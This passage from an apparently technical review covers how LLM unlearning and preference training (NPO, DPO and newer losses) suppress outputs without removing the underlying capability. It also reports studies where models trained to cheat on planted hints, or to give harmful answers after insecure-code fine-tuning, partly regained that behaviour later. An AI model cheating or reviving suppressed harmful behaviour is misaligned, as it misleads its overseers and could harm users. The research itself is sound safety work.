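In the earlier example, "I", "Sure" and "First" have scores of 2, 1 and 0. If $m$ keeps only the highest score and α is 1, "I" has probability 0.21 in the forgetting distribution and 0.94 in the remembering one, while "Sure" has 0.58 and 0.05. If training treats both distributions as fixed targets, the push on each token's score is proportional to its forgetting probability minus its remembering probability: −0.72 for "I", +0.53 for "Sure" and +0.19 for "First". The model's current probabilities cancel, as they do in DPO when both responses follow the same text, so this push does not have the squeezing effect of a purely negative loss.

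A weakness of this construction is that adding a constant to every score changes $m$ but leaves the softmax unchanged. If the three scores were −1, −2 and −3, the model's probabilities would be the same, but subtracting $m$ would raise the probability of "I" from 0.67 to 0.84. DiPO therefore depends on the highest scores being positive.

On TOFU, DiPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.86 on the three tasks, with a utility between 0.56 and 0.59. This is a large improvement over NPO with a retain loss, which reached a forget quality of 0.45 on the 10% task. On MUSE's news articles, DiPO preserved more of the wanted knowledge than NPO did (51.5 against 40.5), but both models retained most of the unwanted knowledge, with scores of 53.2 and 54.6, down from 62.9 before unlearning.

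### Calibrating the push without a reference model

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, replace NPO's comparison with a reference model. Their loss weights each token by the model's current confidence in it:

$$w = \beta\,\frac{p^\beta}{p^\beta+(1-p)^\beta}$$

When β is 2, the weight is 1.98 for a token with probability 0.9, 1 at 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.1. The push against each token therefore weakens as that token's own probability falls, so it does not fade early for long passages.

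CALIBURN was tested on knowledge of the Harry Potter books, using Llama-3.2-3B, and on hazardous biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, using Zephyr 7B. MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, measures general knowledge. The KL term keeps the model's predictions on retain data close to the original ones.

| Method | Harry Potter knowledge | MMLU | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
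| Before unlearning | 39.99 | 60.45 | 63.70 | 58.10 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 24.87 | 24.65 | 25.25 |
| NPO | 25.21 | 54.79 | 62.69 | 56.88 |
| NPO with KL term | 33.62 | 59.47 | 63.16 | 57.67 |
| CALIBURN | 2.29 | 52.17 | 28.36 | 51.37 |
| CALIBURN with KL term | 0.00 | 59.48 | – | – |

NPO barely affected the biology score, while gradient ascent left the model scoring no better than chance on everything. CALIBURN removed nearly as much knowledge as gradient ascent but did much less damage to the model's other abilities. But RMU, an older method that disturbs a model's internal representations of the forget set, kept the MMLU score at 57.18 with a biology score of 31.89 when it had retain data.

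Most of CALIBURN's advantage seems to come from treating tokens separately. After training on 132 questions and answers about Harry Potter, it scored 0.74. Restoring a fixed reference model raised the score to 21.16, and weighting whole responses instead of tokens raised it to 35.04.

A score of zero may also be too low. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on the same books, a retrained model still scored 30.1 on the knowledge it had never seen. Their base model was different, but the figure suggests that a model whose answers have no overlap with the right ones has learned to avoid them.

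### NPO against newer methods

Results for NPO vary so much between papers that it is hard to judge the method from any one of them. On TOFU's 10% task, Qin and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.45 even with a retain loss, while *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports 0.76 for NPO on Llama-3.2-3B. In the second case, model utility hardly changed, but the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on the retain set fell from 79.1 to 57.3.

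Yüce and colleagues made the fairest comparison because they tuned every method with the same procedure. They used TOFU's 10% task with Llama-3.1-8B and RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, with Phi-3-Mini. A language model judged answers to several paraphrases of each question and counted the worst case, so a model could not pass by avoiding one wording. The table gives the percentage reduction in the forget score, the percentage loss on retained answers, and the difference between them, set to zero if negative.

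| Method | TOFU: forgotten / lost | TOFU: net | RWKU: forgotten / lost | RWKU: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 39.7 / 17.3 | 22.4 | 81.9 / 36.7 | 45.2 |
| DPO with refusals | 59.5 / 15.0 | 44.5 | 12.3 / 17.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 48.0 / 5.0 | 43.0 | 47.6 / 39.1 | 8.5 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 / 6.5 | 62.8 | 51.8 / 29.7 | 22.1 |
| RMU | 87.2 / 1.3 | 85.9 | – | – |
| ATWU | 95.2 / 3.5 | 91.7 | 81.4 / 22.7 | 58.7 |

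NPO no longer leads on either benchmark. On RWKU it did worse than gradient ascent with a retain loss, the method it was meant to replace. SimNPO, which drops the reference model and divides the log-probability by response length, improved on NPO in both tests. This fits the objection that NPO's training signal weakens too early on long responses. Each result comes from a single run, but the gaps are large.

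Better token selection only partly closes the gap between NPO and ATWU. Adding ATWU's learned weights to NPO raised its net score on RWKU from 8.5 to 18.9, still far below the 58.7 that ATWU achieved with its own loss.

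## What remains in the model after a response is suppressed

A model can stop giving an answer in one wording and keep giving it in another. Preference and unlearning losses act on exact strings, and a drop in one string's probability doesn't show that the model produces that kind of behaviour less often, or that it has lost the capability behind it. Users notice the behaviour, and the capability matters once someone trains the model further or uses it in a new setting.

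### The same behaviour in other words

Suppose training makes one recorded harmful answer 15 times less likely. The table shows two places where its probability could go.

| Answer to a dangerous request | Before | After, the rewording gains | After, all other answers gain in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded harmful answer | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Same instructions, reworded | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
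| Other harmful answers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| All harmful answers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The log-probability of the recorded answer falls by 2.7 nats in both cases, but the model gives harmful answers exactly as often as before in one case and only slightly less often in the other.

Users would almost never see a long recorded answer word for word, so training against it changes the model's behaviour only if the effect carries over to other wordings. Overlapping gradients help it do so. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, rewordings of the dispreferred responses also became less likely, though more slowly than the originals.

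Unlearning experiments show that a model can still state a fact in other words after a recorded answer is suppressed. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to train Llama-3.2-1B to forget a tenth of the invented authors in TOFU. For a question about which language an author writes her books in, NPO cut the recorded answer's probability score from 0.98 to 0.06 and its word overlap with the model's reply from 1.00 to 0.20. But the model's reply, "She mainly writes in English", still gave the fact it was supposed to forget.

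That example alone is weak evidence, because a model that had never seen the author might also guess English. The researchers therefore compared NPO's answers with those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors. They also collected alternative answers from the original model, sorted them by likelihood, and had a language model judge how close each was in meaning to the recorded answer. The most likely alternatives were the closest. NPO's answers were almost as close, and considerably closer than the retrained model's.

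During training, NPO made these close alternatives more likely as it made the recorded answers less likely. Li and colleagues attribute this to the squeezing effect. Gradient ascent did the same at first, but then the model broke down and the alternatives became less likely too.

Their remedy, BS-S, samples the model's own confident answers to the forget questions and trains against those too. When Llama-3.1-8B had to forget 5% of the authors, BS-S raised a combined score for forgetting and general ability from NPO's 0.53 to 0.60, close to the retrained model's 0.62. When it had to forget 10%, the gain was only 0.01.

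Unlearning methods other than NPO also leak. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods and found that they typically erase the exact wording of a fact. The models could still produce paraphrased answers, and their intermediate layers still contained the facts.

### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

A model that no longer produces a behaviour in any wording may still be capable of it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for such a capability inside GPT-2 Medium after DPO training against toxic text, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*.

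The training data consisted of 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation in each pair normally, and the dispreferred one while a classifier steered it towards toxic language. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

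Each neuron in the network has a fixed value vector, which it multiplies by its current activation and adds to the model's internal state. To find the neurons tied to toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal states for 561,808 online comments. They then selected the value vectors closest in direction to the probe's. When their neurons are active, these vectors raise the scores of swear words and insults.

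After DPO, all the model's weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. This alone is weak evidence that the capability for toxic output remained, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 can differ by 14% of that length, and small changes across many layers can add up. The stronger evidence is that the toxic value vectors were still in place while their activations had dropped. Small changes spread over many neurons in earlier layers had slightly shifted the model's internal state, which then activated the toxic neurons less. The researchers conclude that DPO bypassed the capability and did not remove it.

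Researchers who set out to recover suppressed behaviour, in this model and in others, have often succeeded.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, with the same training pairs. They used activation patching, which sets chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons explain DPO's effect, patching them should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does. The toxicity scores come from a different classifier, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

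| Model | Original | DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium but only 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect comes from four much larger groups of neurons. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation times the alignment of its value vector with the toxic direction. Either factor can be negative, so there are four ways to lower the contribution, illustrated here with invented numbers and an alignment of 1 or −1.

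| Value vector points | Activation, before → after | Contribution to toxicity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | 0.5 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| Towards toxicity | −0.1 → −0.2 | −0.1 → −0.2 |
| Away from toxicity | 0.5 → 0.6 | −0.5 → −0.6 |
| Away from toxicity | −0.2 → −0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 |

Together, these groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is 52% to 58% of all neurons, so patching them should lower toxicity almost by construction. Patching can even lower it more than DPO does, because it leaves out the neurons that DPO moved towards toxicity. However, the experiment does show that DPO's effect is spread thinly over the network, with no small set of neurons accounting for it.

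Both papers, which share Andrew Lee as an author, report that DPO barely changes the weights and leaves the toxic value vectors in place. Lee and colleagues describe the small changes as steering the model around a few toxic neurons, but Yang and colleagues find that this is a minor part of the effect and that the rest comes from many neurons with no obvious link to toxic words. They infer that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could expose them.

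Either account may not hold for every preference loss. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods and tested how well a linear probe could tell preferred from dispreferred responses by the models' internal states. KTO and GRPO made the two easier to separate, PPO and SimPO made little difference, and DPO made them harder to separate in Llama-3.2 and Qwen3. A probe can do worse even if the model keeps the capability, because the model may now represent the same information in a different direction. The researchers did find that DPO rotated features that the original and trained models share.

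### When harmless training brings answers back

If a capability survives, later training might restore the behaviour by accident. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat after it had unlearned ten TOFU authors. The target questions ask for an author's full name, given a place and date of birth. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on one of two harmless datasets, neither containing the target questions.

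One dataset contained questions about other details of the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. In one set of runs, the model gave none of the forgotten names even after 47 training steps on this dataset. The other dataset had questions asking for the full names of different authors, and after 23 steps on it, the model gave 80% of the forgotten names.

Gradient similarity explains much of the difference. Questions asking for other authors' names had gradients much closer to those of the forgotten answers, so training on them also made the forgotten answers more likely. Unlearning had also suppressed the stock opening of each answer ("The full name of the author is") more than the name itself. Later training restored the opening, and the model then produced the name again.

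*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a more general account, which the harmful answers in the first table can illustrate. Training could cut their total probability from 0.80 to 0.02 while the recorded answer, the rewording and the others stayed in a ratio of 3 to 3 to 2. Any later training that raised the total would then make all of them more likely again. The paper presents this only as a candidate explanation, and its theory covers knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, not in pre-training.

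Yoon and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on DPO. They trained some models to refuse the target questions, using either DPO or SFT on "I don't know" answers, and compared them with models that had unlearned through gradient ascent or NPO. The refusing models stopped giving the names sooner. But when they were trained on the name questions about other authors, they recovered nearly all the names within a few steps, while the unlearned models recovered fewer. This test especially disadvantages refusal training, because the later data trains the model to answer the kind of question it had learned to refuse.

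Rewriting the forget questions in many forms before unlearning made the forgetting more durable. With 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, no names came back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, probably because it needed fewer steps to forget.

Researchers disagree about which later training data risks restoring forgotten material. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports stronger recovery when the later data overlaps more with that material. Yoon and colleagues note that its datasets differed in size, so some models were trained for more steps than others. When they equalized the steps, most of the advantage of related data disappeared, and in a test on Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as text about the books. However, they counted the highest recovery at any step, which overstates how much a typical run would restore.

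Ordinary instruction tuning can restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), after a model had unlearned a set of news articles, researchers fine-tuned it on general instructions to repair its ability to answer questions. The training also restored its knowledge of the news, although the instructions were unlikely to contain any of it.

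Safety training can weaken in the same way. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning without harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 11.7% to 21.3% in Mistral 7B and from 2.4% to 4.7% in Qwen 7B.

But suppressed behavior often returns only partly, and sometimes it doesn't return. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat by following planted hints to wrong answers, then suppressed the cheating with SFT on honest solutions. The cheating rate fell from 70.3% to 5.9%. Further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised it to 11.1%, still well below the model's original rate of 26.1%, before it was trained to cheat. In Qwen3-4B, the same training raised the rate only from 3.9% to 4.5%. A broader tendency to give harmful answers,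 which GPT-OSS-20B had picked up from training on insecure code, hardly returned. The experiments did not include DPO.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models stayed at roughly the level of misalignment they had at the end of post-training, even after long harmless fine-tuning, and did not return to their level before post-training.

A suppressed behaviour can also reappear without further training, in situations that the usual tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. After that, the model gave almost no harmful answers on standard tests, but it still gave some on two of the eight test questions when the system prompt resembled the original coding data.

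### Which aims need removal

For many purposes, it doesn't matter that a capability remains. *SoK*, a review of unlearning research (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), argues that suppression may be enough in commercial products as long as the model doesn't reproduce the unwanted material in expected use. The toxicity results fit this view. A company that runs its own chatbot mainly needs it to stop insulting people, and can retest it after each round of training. The company may also want to keep the underlying capability, since a model that moderates comments has to recognize insults.

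The argument that suppression is enough is weaker when the developer loses control of the model. Anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights, and the developer can't test the result. If the suppressed material is hazardous, such as instructions for making a weapon, recovering even part of it may be enough to do harm. Ren and colleagues list filtering harmful knowledge as a use for which suppression may suffice, but that seems safe only while the developer controls access and further training.

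Training a model not to output personal data may not satisfy data protection law, because the model may still contain the data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. No theory guarantees that gradient ascent or its variants remove the influence of training data from a language model, so a developer who needs that guarantee may have to retrain the model without the data.

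Even removing an answer from a model would not guarantee that the model never gives it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that generative models can produce content that is not in their training data. A developer who needs to rule out a particular answer would therefore have to suppress it as well as remove it.
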